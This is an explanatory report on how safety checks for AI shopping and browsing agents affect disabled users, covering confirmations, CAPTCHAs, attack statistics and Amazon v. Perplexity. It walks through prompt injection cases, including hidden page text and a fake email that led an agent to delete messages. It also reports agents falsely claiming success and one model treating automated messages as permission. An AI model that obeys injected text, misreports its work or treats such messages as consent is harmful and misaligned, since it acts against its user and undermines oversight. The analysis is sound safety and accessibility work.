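# Safety checks on AI agents and access for disabled people who rely on them

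## AI agents, assistive technology and the checks that stop them

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by operating software, for example by clicking and typing in a browser. The user states a goal in ordinary language, such as booking a table for four on Friday, and the agent finds the site, fills in the form and sometimes pays. OpenAI and Meta both launched agents for the general public in September 2026. By late October, people had downloaded Meta's agent, Muse, more than 10 million times, according to The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* (2026).

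Most people use an agent to save effort, but some disabled people use one because they find websites and apps difficult or impossible to operate by themselves. For them, the agent serves as assistive technology, meaning equipment or software that helps with tasks a disability makes difficult. People already depend on simpler forms of AI for this kind of help. Hanuschock and Silverman (2026), in *Innovation for Access*, analysed a survey by the American Foundation for the Blind. Of the blind and low-vision respondents who used AI to describe pictures or read print, 51% did so at least once a day, and 21% said that an AI mistake had hurt them.

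An agent can do more damage than a bad picture description because it can act, for example by buying the wrong thing or sending money to the wrong person. It is also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in a page, message or file and the agent mistakes it for instructions from its user. Companies therefore add safety friction, meaning any step that is intended to prevent harm but takes the user time or effort, or can make the task fail. A step that takes most customers a few seconds can stop someone from finishing the task if she turned to an agent because she could not work the page herself.

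### One task, four ways of doing it

To find an item in an online shop and put it in the basket, an agent works in a loop. It reads the current state of the page, picks one action, such as clicking a button or typing words, carries it out, and reads the page again. *Build agent-friendly websites*, Google's guidance for web developers by Kulikowski and More, lists three forms in which an agent can receive a page: a screenshot, the underlying HTML code, and the accessibility tree, a structured description of the page that browsers produce for assistive technology. Most current agents combine them.

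A blind customer doing the job on her own would normally use a screen reader, software that speaks the contents of a screen or sends them to a braille display. She uses a keyboard or touch gestures to move from one element to the next, or to jump between headings with shortcuts. In *Native Speakers* (Lamb, 2026), a blind IT professional says, "It's all linear. Line by line, character by character."

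In *A11y-CUA Dataset*, Gubbi Mohanbabu, Natalie and colleagues (2026) compared how eight sighted people and eight blind or low-vision people did 60 everyday computer tasks, such as finding a 10-inch frying pan on Walmart's site and adding it to the cart. Sighted participants took 92 seconds a task on average and succeeded 99% of the time. Blind and low-vision participants took 211 seconds and succeeded 85% of the time. They acted slightly more often per second than the sighted group, but they needed about 179 key presses where sighted people needed 73 actions of any kind. Nearly three-quarters of those presses were arrow or Tab keys that only moved them around the screen. They also repeated actions to make sure the first attempt had worked. They had used screen readers for 14 years on average, so inexperience does not explain the gap.

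In *Accessibility and the agentic web*, Léonie Watson (2025), a blind accessibility specialist, writes that a shopping site can work well with her screen reader and still leave her unable to choose a product. She describes a shop whose text gives a jumper's colour, neckline and fabric but not whether it is ribbed or plain, or where it falls on the body. A sighted shopper can see those details in the photograph. Taylor (2026) writes in *Retail Checkout Accessibility* that he can browse and fill a cart smoothly, then hit barriers at checkout that make him abandon the purchase.

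A switch user controls the device with one or a few buttons, which select from options that the software highlights in turn. If the highlight moves once a second and "Add to basket" is the fortieth item on the page, the user waits 40 seconds to press once. If she presses late, she has to wait for the highlight to come round again. Software can shorten this by highlighting whole regions first, then rows, then single items. Typing works the same way through an on-screen keyboard, so a 16-digit card number takes 16 waits. The user may see and understand everything on the page but be unable to act on it quickly, and every extra button adds time and fatigue.

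A person with a cognitive disability may have no physical trouble using a shopping website but may struggle to choose among thirty similar loaves, remember what is already in the basket, understand an error message, or finish before the session times out. Watson mentions people who are overwhelmed by the amount of information on a website. An agent can reduce the choice among thirty loaves to one question, but a check that displays a dense paragraph and two buttons brings back part of the difficulty.

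### Why agents use channels built for disabled people

A screen reader can work from a page's accessibility tree instead of the picture on the screen. When a browser loads a page, it converts the code into an internal model of the page's contents, then builds the tree from that model. MDN's *Accessibility tree* lists four properties for each object in the tree: a name, a description, a role (such as button, link or checkbox) and a state (such as ticked or unticked, open or closed). The Scottish Government's *Document Object Model and the Accessibility Tree* gives the example of a button for posting a comment. The tree records the button's role ("button"), name ("Post Comment") and state ("focusable", meaning that a keyboard user can move to it), but not its colour or position on the screen.

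A screen reader needs an accessibility interface to receive the tree's description of a page and to press the button. This interface is the part of an operating system that lets assistive technology read the screen and act in other apps. According to Android Developers, assistive apps on Android have been able to select buttons on a user's behalf since 2011 and to scroll lists and work with text fields since 2012.

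Both channels suit agents well. Analysing screenshots is slow and expensive, whereas the tree is a compact list of what a page contains and what a visitor can do there. Kulikowski and More call it a "high-fidelity map". OpenAI's *Publishers and Developers* page advises site owners to improve their ARIA, the labels and roles that developers add to a page's code for screen readers, because the agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser also relies on them. Microsoft's Playwright MCP, a tool that connects AI models to a browser, gives them accessibility snapshots instead of screenshots, according to SitePoint. The accessibility interface also reaches into other companies' apps without a special connection to each one. Switch users need this access, and it would also be useful to agent developers and thieves.

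Because of this overlap, some people treat the two kinds of software as closely related. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, observed that agents "share many of the characteristics of assistive technologies". Lamb overstates the similarity by arguing that an agent and a screen reader user are in the same position because neither can see the interface. Agents do use screenshots, and Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues found that an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, completed 78% of their tasks when working in its usual way but only 42% when confined to the keyboard. In that test, the agent worked much more like a sighted person than a screen reader user. Lamb also grants that people need things an agent never does, such as a manageable pace and plain language.

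Using the same accessibility interface as assistive technology doesn't guarantee that an agent will work well, either. In *Are We There Yet?*, Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues (2026) had eight blind people use an agent that worked through this interface on their own Windows computers for three weeks. The participants issued 1,258 commands, mostly in office programs, and the agent fully completed 52.5% of them. It ran on GPT-5, which newer models have since overtaken, so the figure is a poor guide to what agents can do today. Some participants avoided giving the agent anything that involved banking, passwords or personal documents, and this caution may persist even as agents improve.

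Flanagan (2026), in *AI Agents, Accessibility, and an Uncertain Future for the Web*, reports on discussions of AI agents and accessibility at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a web standards body. Flanagan considers it unsettled whether business spending on agent-friendly sites will help disabled visitors, harm them or make no difference to them. Adrian Roselli, an accessibility specialist, criticizes OpenAI's advice about labels in *OpenAI, ARIA, and SEO: Making the Web Worse* (2025).

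### Who imposes the checks

It helps to sort the checks by who imposes them, because that settles who could change them.

The developer of an AI agent decides when it must stop. In a confirmation, the agent pauses and asks the user to approve an action. Anthropic's Claude Duet, for example, makes online purchases with the user's approval. In a takeover, the agent stops and the user must operate the page, for example to type a password. Developers also block some sites entirely. These checks mostly protect the user from the agent's own mistakes and from prompt injection, and disabled users do not always resent them. CoBrowse, the shopping agent that Watson describes, will search, compare and fill a basket but leaves checkout to the customer, which she calls "a reasonable limitation for security reasons".

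A website's operator has a different concern, which is who or what is visiting. The site may use a human-verification test, which tries to establish that a visitor is a person and not a program. The form most people know is the CAPTCHA, which sets a puzzle or monitors behaviour. The site may also send a one-time code to the customer's phone, or block anything that looks automated. Websites used such checks, and blind people complained about them, long before agents existed. *CAPTCHA Be Gone from Accessible Apps Removes Another Barrier to Accessibility*, an older article from the American Foundation for the Blind, says that having to identify an image stops a blind person more abruptly than almost anything else on the web.

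*Why Some Websites Are Blocking AI Agents From Accessing The Web* (Parvez, 2026) explains that some sites block agents on purpose and others by accident. Walmart's verification checks blocked Muse even though Walmart is a partner of Meta's, and Walmart said it had not designed them to do so, according to InternetUA's *Обмеження та заборони* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Parvez's article. Amazon blocks Muse deliberately. JPMorgan Chase also deliberately blocks agents that log in with a customer's credentials and read the screen to move money, a method its finance chief called unsafe. A company's motives for blocking agents can be mixed. The Straits Times points out that Amazon keeps outside shopping agents off its site while promoting its own.

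The operating system or app store controls which apps may use the accessibility interface. Google Play, for instance, forbids apps from using it to plan and carry out actions autonomously. It also lets apps declare that their main purpose is to support disabled people, and those that pass a review of this claim are verified accessibility tools. A user never sees a prompt about this kind of limit and finds only that the agent cannot do on her phone what it does in her browser.

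### A grocery order with six stops

Suppose a blind customer tells an agent in her browser to reorder last week's groceries from her usual shop for under $80. She has to get past six checks before the order goes through.

| Stop | Who imposes it | Harm it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Permission for the site | The agent's developer | The agent strays to a site she never meant to use, perhaps because of a prompt injection |
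| A puzzle | The shop | Programs try out stolen passwords or buy up stock in bulk |
| A one-time code | The shop | A stranger who has her password gets into her account |
| A substitution to choose | The agent's developer, once the shop has run out of something | She receives food she cannot eat, or a bill over her limit |
| Approval of the purchase | The agent's developer | The agent places an order she did not ask for |
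| Approval by the bank | Her bank | Someone else spends her money |

A screen reader user can answer an agent's permission prompt with one key press if her screen reader announces it. If it doesn't, she keeps waiting, unaware that the agent needs her answer. When a website shows a puzzle made of a grid of photographs, the agent hands control to her to solve it. When a website sends a code to her phone, she has to listen to it there, return to the computer, find the right field and type the digits before they expire.

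Then the shop turns out to have no oat milk and offers two replacements, one made with almonds. This stop differs from the others because only she can decide what she is willing to drink. To decide, she needs the ingredients and prices, which the shop may show only in a picture. When the agent asks her to approve the purchase, it reports a total of $78.40. A sighted customer could check the basket at a glance, but she has to go through it line by line with the screen reader or trust the agent's report. Finally, her bank asks her to approve the payment in its own app, which may have accessibility faults too.

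She would face four of the six even without an agent. The puzzle, the code, the missing oat milk and the bank are part of ordinary online shopping, although automated browsing may well make the puzzle more likely. Only the site permission and the purchase approval exist because she used an agent, and those are the two its developer could most easily redesign.

One way to redesign these checks is to use standing permissions, or advance approval for a class of actions within stated limits, such as a shop, a maximum sum and an end date. Walmart announced a similar system in October 2026. Its customers will be able to register an agent and either approve every purchase or let the agent buy without asking up to a limit such as $50, $100 or $200, The Straits Times reported. With a $100 limit, the customer's $78.40 order would need no separate approval under Walmart's rules, though her bank could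 still stop it.

### Three views and four questions

People who have thought about this conflict tend towards one of three views:

- The checks should apply to every user, because a mistaken or hijacked agent can rob a disabled customer as easily as anyone else, and criminals would exploit any exemption.
- An agent is the disabled user's own tool, as a screen reader is, so whoever blocks the agent shuts out the person.
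- Websites should come first, because a shop that met the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), the W3C's standard for accessible websites, would leave far fewer customers needing an agent to buy food.

Four questions divide them:

1. Can a human-verification test keep programs out without keeping disabled people out as well?
2. Does a confirmation protect a user who cannot easily check what is on the screen?
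3. Can a platform exempt assistive technology from its limits without letting attackers in by the same route?
4. May disabled people choose to run more risk than the default settings allow?

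## The case for checks that apply to every user

Agent developers and website operators can defend their checks without mentioning disability, because the argument doesn't depend on who the user is. For developers it goes like this:

1. Agents make mistakes, and outsiders can hijack them.
2. Some actions, such as emailing a private document to a stranger, are impossible to take back.
3. An agent cannot vouch for itself, since whatever led it astray may also have distorted its account of what it did.
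4. So a person must approve those actions before the agent takes them.

If this is right, exempting disabled users would do them no favours.

### Mistakes and false reports

Most of the evidence on mistakes comes from the companies that build agents. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), a safety report on an early browser agent, describes a test in which the agent attempted 100 everyday tasks with its safeguards off. It made 13 errors, eight of which a user could have corrected within minutes. In the other five, which were worse, the agent emailed the wrong person, ordered the wrong food, put the wrong date on a medication reminder, and twice removed the labels from a batch of emails.

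Models have improved a lot since then, but Google still warns users in *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* that its agent may buy something without permission, put the wrong quantity in the basket, or report a task as finished when it isn't.

Developers don't let an agent certify its own work because agents can falsely report success. For OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), testers gave two models a task that called for a web search, disabled the search tool, and counted how often the final answer failed to mention the problem. The older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, left it out ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra.

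The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found a stranger fault when it tested Astra in simulated hacking exercises. Astra often (81%) tried to ask the user's permission for certain actions, but sometimes (27%) went ahead after receiving only automated messages. In some of those cases, its written reasoning showed that it had recognised the messages as automated. Hacking exercises differ greatly from buying groceries, but an agent that accepts an automated reply as permission shouldn't decide what counts as permission. *Computer use*, OpenAI's guidance for developers, states that only direct instructions from the user count as permission and that text on the screen never does, however urgent it looks.

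### How a web page can hijack an agent

Prompt injection works because a language model receives the user's request and the contents of a web page as one stream of input, and nothing reliably marks which instructions the model should follow.

Suppose a user asks an agent to find a pancake recipe and put the ingredients in her basket. At the bottom of the recipe page, a prankster has written in white text on a white background that shopping assistants should also add twelve jars of pickled beetroot. A sighted visitor can't see the sentence, though a screen reader might well speak it because it ignores colour. An agent that reads the page's text will also read the sentence, and will buy the beetroot if it follows the instruction.

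Attackers can put instructions in the emails and web pages that an agent reads. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome* (2025) describes a test of the company's browser extension with an email that posed as a notice from the user's employer. The email asked for messages to be deleted for "mailbox hygiene" and said that no further confirmation was necessary. Claude deleted the user's emails without asking. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* gives the example of an agent that, while looking for a restaurant, reads a malicious comment telling it to fetch a password reset code from the user's Gmail and send it to an attacker's site.

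The harm an attack can do depends on what the agent can access. Google's agent can use every site on which the user is signed in. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* recommends a separate browser profile with no access to banking, healthcare or government accounts. That advice is easy to follow for someone who uses an agent to compare flights, but a woman who can't operate her bank's website unaided may need the agent for exactly those accounts. If she also relies on it to read her email and browse shops, it processes far more text written by strangers while having access to far more of her life. She therefore has more to lose from a hijacking than an occasional user does, and she also encounters more of the checks.

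### Where three products stop

OpenAI has retired ChatGPT agent. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the replacement works in a browser on a remote computer and is part of ChatGPT Work, a paid service. Claude in Chrome and Google's auto browse work in the user's own browser. The table gives their rules as of late 2026.

| | OpenAI's cloud browser | Claude in Chrome | Google's auto browse |
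|---|---|---|---|
| Approval modes | For new websites only: always ask (the default), auto approve, always allow | Manual, automatic, skip all approvals | The user reviews a plan before each task |
| Agent must ask first | Bookings, payments and other actions that are hard to reverse or commit the user to something | Granting authorizations, changing permission settings, entering sensitive information | Sending messages, submitting forms, changing data, scheduling events, opening sites with highly sensitive financial or health data |
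| User must do it | Entering passwords and security codes; any step where the agent gets stuck | Purchases, opening accounts, permanent deletions | Completing a payment, accepting terms of service, opening an account |
| Human-verification test | The site may block the agent, and the user then opens the page herself | The agent may not bypass a CAPTCHA | The help page has no rule |

These differences matter a lot to the blind customer with the $78.40 grocery order. With OpenAI's agent, she can answer a question in the chat and let the agent place the order, if the shop allows the agent on its site. With Google's, she has to take over and finish the payment on the shop's own page, which may be the page she couldn't use before. Claude in Chrome can't place the order at all, whichever approval mode she has chosen. The three companies have set different limits for much the same risk, so the four-step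 argument may show that some check is necessary, but it doesn't show which one.

The approval modes also differ in what they control. OpenAI's apply only to visiting websites, so a user who picks "always allow" is still asked before a payment. In Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, users in manual mode approve each action, or approve a plan at the start in the older version of the side panel. In automatic mode, the default in the newer panel, a safety check allows each action, blocks it or refers it to the user. If the check keeps blocking actions, Claude goes back to asking about every step, so a user who chose this mode to avoid prompts may suddenly get a run of them. The guide describes Claude as never pausing to ask in the third mode, but it also lists a few actions that need explicit permission in every mode.

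Signing in is now easier in some of these products. Google's agent can have the browser's password manager fill in a login once the user has allowed it for that site, and the 1Password service does the same for Claude. For a switch user, one approval can replace typing a password letter by letter. With OpenAI's agent, a second model first checks the login request for signs of phishing. The agent then pauses and shows a secure form, where the user types the password and any security code. After that, the user stays signed in for later tasks until the session expires.

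None of the three companies tells users that its agent will get past a CAPTCHA for them. But OpenAI advises outside developers that their own agents may solve one if they ask the user immediately beforehand, as they must before confirming a payment. Google warns that its agent may even ask the user to take over a step that it can normally do itself.

### What the attack figures measure

In its 2025 pilot, Anthropic attacked its extension with 123 test cases drawn from 29 scenarios. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without safeguards and 11.2% of the time with them. The agent ran in an autonomous mode that kept some safeguards only for highly sensitive actions, so these rates measure how easily an attacker could fool the system and provide almost no evidence of how many attacks a user would have caught if Claude had asked her.

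Anthropic now reports that attacks succeed less than 0.08% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 with current safeguards, on an internal test that combines attack techniques known to work. The attacks, the model and the safeguards all changed between the earlier test and this one, so the roughly 300-fold difference between the two rates does not measure improvement.

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* offers a fairer comparison. On the pilot's test, no attack succeeded against three recent models, even without the extra safeguards, though Anthropic had also changed how it graded the results. Anthropic then retired that test and collected stronger attacks from professionals. Of the new attacks that reached the model, 17.6% succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, and 3.8% against Opus 5. The best safeguards of November 2025 would have lowered the older model's rate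 only to 16.7%. With today's safeguards, no attacks succeeded against Opus 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5, another current model, all in low-severity scenarios.

The improvement is large and real. The 16.7% is still a reason to be cautious about any low figure, because it shows how badly a defence can do once someone writes better attacks.

Attackers can also try more than once. Gray Swan, a security company, tested OpenAI's models on 1,810 selected attacks and estimated the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts. The estimate was 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra.

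OpenAI's figures for confirmations measure recall, the share of cases needing a confirmation in which the agent asked for one. Operator scored 92% on 607 tasks covering 20 categories of risky action. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports 91.0% for the next agent, a figure OpenAI considered an underestimate, with 100% for financial transactions and 99.9% for high-stakes messages. Those early agents therefore missed some lesser confirmations but almost none of the most serious ones. Recall doesn't measure whether the user, once asked, notices a mistake such as a wrong address.

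The Astra system card comes closer to measuring the effect of confirmations. OpenAI put its models into simulated workplaces full of ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, and counted bad outcomes with and without a policy that told the models when to stop and ask.

| Share of tasks with a bad outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
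|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it should not go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The policy prevented a bad outcome in about eleven of every hundred tasks for Sol, but in fewer than one of every two hundred for Astra. Each confirmation takes the user the same effort whichever model she has, and a switch user needs a lot of effort for each one. The case for frequent approval therefore gets weaker as models get better. It remains strongest for money, where the policy still prevented more than a third of Astra's unauthorized transactions. OpenAI designed these tasks to be treacherous, so the policy probably prevents even fewer errors in ordinary use.

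Even a low rate of successful attacks doesn't justify dropping the check on a bank transfer. If an attacker's text reached a million agents and worked on 0.08% of them, it would hijack 800. Asking those agents' users to confirm the transfer would give them a chance to stop it before the money left.

### Approval fatigue

That last question helps only if the user reads it. Critics of confirmations object that people click "yes" without looking, so the check inconveniences them without protecting anyone. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for when people have approved so many requests that they stop paying close attention to them.

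The best evidence comes from Claude Code, a programming tool that used to ask users for approval before running commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so that figure alone proves little. The company therefore paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while an automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% for dangerous commands shown early in a session to about 5% for those shown after 50 or more requests.

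There are good reasons to distrust the 13.6% as an estimate for shoppers. Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it published the study to explain why it was making the automated check the default. The testers were not risking their own files, and a line of code is harder to judge than a basket of groceries. But these reasons don't explain the fall from 17% to 5%, which would be expected if the testers were getting tired.

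An agent can't be relied on to judge its own commands, but the study undercuts the developers' conclusion that a person must therefore do it, because a separate program did the job far better than the testers. The testers caught only six dangerous commands that the program missed, so using both would have stopped 943 instead of 937. Anthropic acted on this in October 2026, when it announced automatic approval as the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on several of its paid plans.

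The case for asking every user still holds when only the user can answer the question. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, so they evidently do push back when the question is about what they want. A program can recognise a command that would wipe a disk, but only the customer can say whether they would rather go without milk than drink the almond kind. In line with this, OpenAI advises developers to have the agent do all the safe work first, pause immediately before the risky step, explain the action and the risk, and combine several imminent actions into one request.

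People who want the same checks for everyone have their own reason to want fewer of them, because users who are asked too often learn to turn the checks off. Among Claude Code users, 62% had at some point bypassed permission checks or told the tool to stop asking about commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Someone who needs a minute to answer each prompt has more reason than most to turn them off.

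### What the website's operator needs

A shop gains very little from the developer's confirmation step. It can't see whether the agent asked the user for approval. Approval shows that the user wants the purchase, but a thief would approve too, so the shop still wouldn't know whether the user is entitled to make it.

An online shop's worries include account theft, card fraud and scraping. To steal accounts, criminals take passwords leaked from one website and use programs to try them on others, thousands at a time. To the shop, a burst of automated logins from a data centre can look much the same whether it comes from thieves or from customers whose agents run on remote computers. When someone buys with a stolen card and the real cardholder disputes the charge, the shop can lose both the goods and the money. Scraping programs copy prices, stock levels and reviews in bulk, which uses up the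 shop's computing capacity and often helps a competitor.

OpenAI's agents run into human-verification tests on other sites, but the company evidently still finds such tests worth using. It protects its own site with puzzles, and *CAPTCHAs in ChatGPT* states that their purpose is to reduce bot activity and spam. OpenAI also warned of a greater volume of automated spam and fraud when it opened the model behind Operator to outside developers in March 2025.

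Website operators also want agents to identify themselves, an issue in Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity over its shopping agent. Browsers traditionally do this by sending a line of text with their name and version, but any program can send the same line. AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*, an entry in a catalogue hosted by MIT, records that requests from OpenAI's former agent could carry a line resembling ordinary Chrome's. But the agent also signed each request cryptographically, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* describes the same method for its replacement. The website fetches a public key from OpenAI and uses it to check the signature, which an impostor can't forge without the matching private key. A shop can then admit ChatGPT without admitting every program that claims to be Chrome.

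The signature identifies OpenAI's software, not the customer using it. A thief with a ChatGPT subscription gets the same signature as everyone else, so the shop still has reason to send a one-time code to the account holder's phone. Signing also makes an agent easier to refuse. OpenAI lets each website decide whether to allow agents, so a shop may turn away a disabled customer's agent because it identifies itself as one.

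## The case that an agent is the disabled user's own tool

A shop that turns away a customer's agent can say that it has nothing against the customer, who is welcome to do her own shopping. The tool argument is that this welcome is worthless to someone who can't use the shop without the agent. It goes like this:

1. A website that admits a person must also admit the tools she needs to use it.
2. A screen reader is such a tool.
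3. An agent that follows its user's directions is like a screen reader in every way that matters here.
4. So a website that blocks the agent blocks the person.

Hardly anyone disputes the second premise. Browsers don't report screen reader use to websites, so website owners have rarely had the chance to object to it.

The first premise has a broad and a narrow version. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, a blog post by a former Mozilla employee, defends the broad version, in which people may visit a website with whatever software they like. It quotes a Mozilla document saying that people who browse with assistive technology "need not ask the site's permission", any more than people who block trackers or change the colours. Under this version nobody has to prove a disability, but it also protects ticket touts who use bulk-buying software. The narrow version protects only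 the tools a person needs. It excludes the touts but requires someone to decide which tools each person needs.

### From a screen reader to an agent that shops at night

The third premise is the doubtful one. It helps to line up some tools by how much they leave to the user.

| Tool | What the user decides | What the software decides |
|---|---|---|
| Screen reader | Every action | How to turn the page into speech or braille |
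| Voice control, which carries out spoken commands such as "click checkout" | Every action | Which button her words refer to |
| Macro, a recorded series of steps that one command replays | The steps, once, in advance | Nothing |
| Agent that chooses among products | The goal and any limits | Which pages to open, what to compare and what to buy |
| Agent that runs unattended | The goal and any limits, perhaps weeks earlier | All of that, and when to do it |

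Voice control sometimes misinterprets a command and presses the wrong button, but people still consider it the user's tool. So mistakes alone can't disqualify an agent from being the user's tool too.

Automation alone doesn't stop software from being the user's own tool either. A switch user who reorders her groceries with one press instead of forty is plainly using a tool, even though the macro clicks faster than any person could. If a ticket tout runs the same macro from ten thousand accounts, he can buy every ticket to a concert. The ticket seller has good reason to stop him because he is using ten thousand accounts, which no disability requires.

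The comparison with a screen reader is weaker when the agent chooses for the user. Suppose a customer asks for a soft loaf without seeds for under $5, and the agent picks one from thirty. A screen reader would have read her all thirty and let her choose. But if she has a cognitive disability, she may use an agent so that she doesn't have to compare thirty loaves, in which case she needs the feature that makes it unlike a screen reader.

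Another difference is harder to excuse, which is that the first three tools in the table act only on the user's commands, whereas an agent may also act on a stranger's or its developer's. A screen reader that reaches the prankster's hidden sentence about pickled beetroot will only read it aloud, but an agent might place an order. Educated Guesswork points out that the company behind an agentic browser could send it commands unrelated to the user's request, and the resulting traffic would still come from the user's computer. Whether an agent follows its user's directions therefore depends on the particular agent.

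An agent that makes choices is more like a human helper than like a screen reader. A sighted friend who chooses a loaf for a blind customer also uses his own judgment, and a misleading label can fool him too. Perplexity, an AI company that makes a shopping agent, has used both comparisons. In public it said software was becoming "labor: an assistant, an employee, an agent", according to AI Central's *Amazon Threatens Perplexity Over AI Shopping Assistant*. In court it argued that its agent acted no differently from a person using a web browser, as Law360's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026) reports.

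The argument still holds after this change, but it is weaker. A shop that lets a blind customer in should normally let her friend in too, though it can throw him out if he starts opening other people's parcels. Similarly, a website should need a reason to exclude an agent, and the agent's conduct could be that reason.

An agent that runs unattended is the least like a screen reader. Suppose a customer tells it to buy cat food whenever the price drops below $20. A seller's listing could hijack it at three in the morning, when nobody is awake to notice. Yet this may be the most useful kind of agent for someone with severe fatigue or memory loss, because she doesn't have to be at the computer at the right moment. The case for admitting it has to rest on the limits she set beforehand, since she isn't directing it at the time.

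### Amazon v. Perplexity

The first US appeals court to rule on whether a shopping agent is its user's tool did so under computer crime law. Neither of Amazon's claims in the case involved disability.

Perplexity's Comet browser has an optional agent called the Assistant. *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), a summary of the ruling by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, explains how the Assistant shops. It takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on what to do next. Only the user's own browser communicates with Amazon.

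In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Amazon's lawyer, Kaba (2025), gave Amazon's account of how its dispute with Perplexity began. In November 2024, Perplexity agreed to keep its agents out of Amazon's store after an earlier feature had placed customers' orders through accounts that Perplexity managed. In August 2025, Amazon found Perplexity's Comet agent in the store, asked Perplexity to make it identify itself, and blocked it when Perplexity refused. Within 24 hours, Perplexity released a version that evaded the block.

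Amazon sued on November 4, 2025, under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California statute. The CFAA makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorization and lets some victims sue. Educated Guesswork separates three objections to Comet in Amazon's complaint.

The complaint warned that criminals could hijack the agent and steal customers' data. That risk is real, but Educated Guesswork notes that ordinary browsers have security holes too, and doubts that the risk alone explains the lawsuit.

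Amazon also objected that Comet spoils the shopping experience. Kaba wrote that the agent might miss the best price or delivery method, and that it didn't offer to add a product to a delivery already on its way. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to suppress a competitor that undermines its advertising and upselling, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). Whatever Amazon's motives, this objection is weakest when the customer is disabled, because a carefully arranged page doesn't help someone who can't navigate it.

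Amazon's last objection was that Comet passed itself off as Google Chrome and so "covertly poses as a human customer". Browsers commonly misname themselves. Vivaldi and Brave, which share much of Chrome's code, often identify themselves as Chrome because some websites switch off features for browsers they don't recognise. But Perplexity kept doing it after Amazon asked it to stop. This is Amazon's best point, because a company that can't tell agents from people on its website can't make sensible rules for agents, including rules that would favour disabled users.

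Amazon argued in a public statement that agents should operate openly and accept a business's refusal to deal with them, as food delivery apps do with restaurants. The comparison is fair for a company that sells a service to millions of people, but it fits an individual customer badly, because nobody expects a blind diner to get the restaurant's permission before a friend reads her the menu.

#### The injunction and the briefs

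On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems and destroy the data they had collected there. She found "strong evidence" of a violation, Jones Day reports. She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. It held that a company could not rely on users' consent to enter their Facebook accounts once Facebook had withdrawn its permission. On that reasoning, a customer's consent doesn't entitle her agent to use Amazon after Amazon has refused it access. The appeals court put Chesney's order on hold about a week later, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

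The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) supported Perplexity. Its *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), filed with the Knight First Amendment Institute, concentrates on journalists and researchers who use automated tools to investigate websites. A separate ACLU article, *Significant Internet Freedom Issues at Stake in Legal Battle*, makes the disability argument. It argues that Amazon's theory would cover any software, not just AI, that automatically handles what a website shows a user after she logs in. Such software includes screen readers, browser extensions that change a page's spacing, and popup blockers, which can make the web safer for people with photosensitive epilepsy.

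The logic is good, though the danger to screen readers was probably remote. Amazon was objecting to shopping agents, and a screen reader that runs entirely on the user's computer gives its maker little contact with websites. Newer screen reader features are closer to Comet. JAWS, a widely used screen reader, can send a picture to remote AI systems and read out the description they return. If a website's objection were enough to make a tool's maker liable, a blind person's access to picture descriptions could depend on whether each online shop she visits objects.

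The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, filed another brief supporting Perplexity, and Mozilla and others joined it. The News/Media Alliance (2026), a publishers' trade group, backed Amazon. In its own brief, Amazon called Comet "a textbook violation" of federal and state law (Konnath, 2026, *Amazon Urges 9th Circ. To Uphold Block On Perplexity AI Bot*).

At the hearing in June, Amazon's lawyer argued that the user couldn't be the only one accessing the store, because the agent would do nothing if the connection between the user's computer and Perplexity were cut. Educated Guesswork replies that Perplexity could have put a less powerful model on the user's own computer, and that Amazon would hardly have been happier with that. Voice control that relies on a remote server also stops working when the connection fails, but it would be odd to conclude that the speech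 recognition company was accessing the store.

#### The ruling of August 4

The Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction. It reasoned that Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's, and that sending instructions to the Assistant isn't the same as entering Amazon's computers. The Assistant couldn't be the intruder either, because the statute applies to persons and the court considered the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted by EFF). The court therefore treated the user as the one who accesses Amazon, "with the help of the Assistant". The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the statute "could expose users themselves to criminal liability" for assisting Perplexity.

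The court used the word "tool" only in deciding who had entered Amazon's computers. It didn't decide that Amazon must let the user bring the tool in, which is what a disabled customer needs. The decision therefore supports the tool argument less than it seems to.

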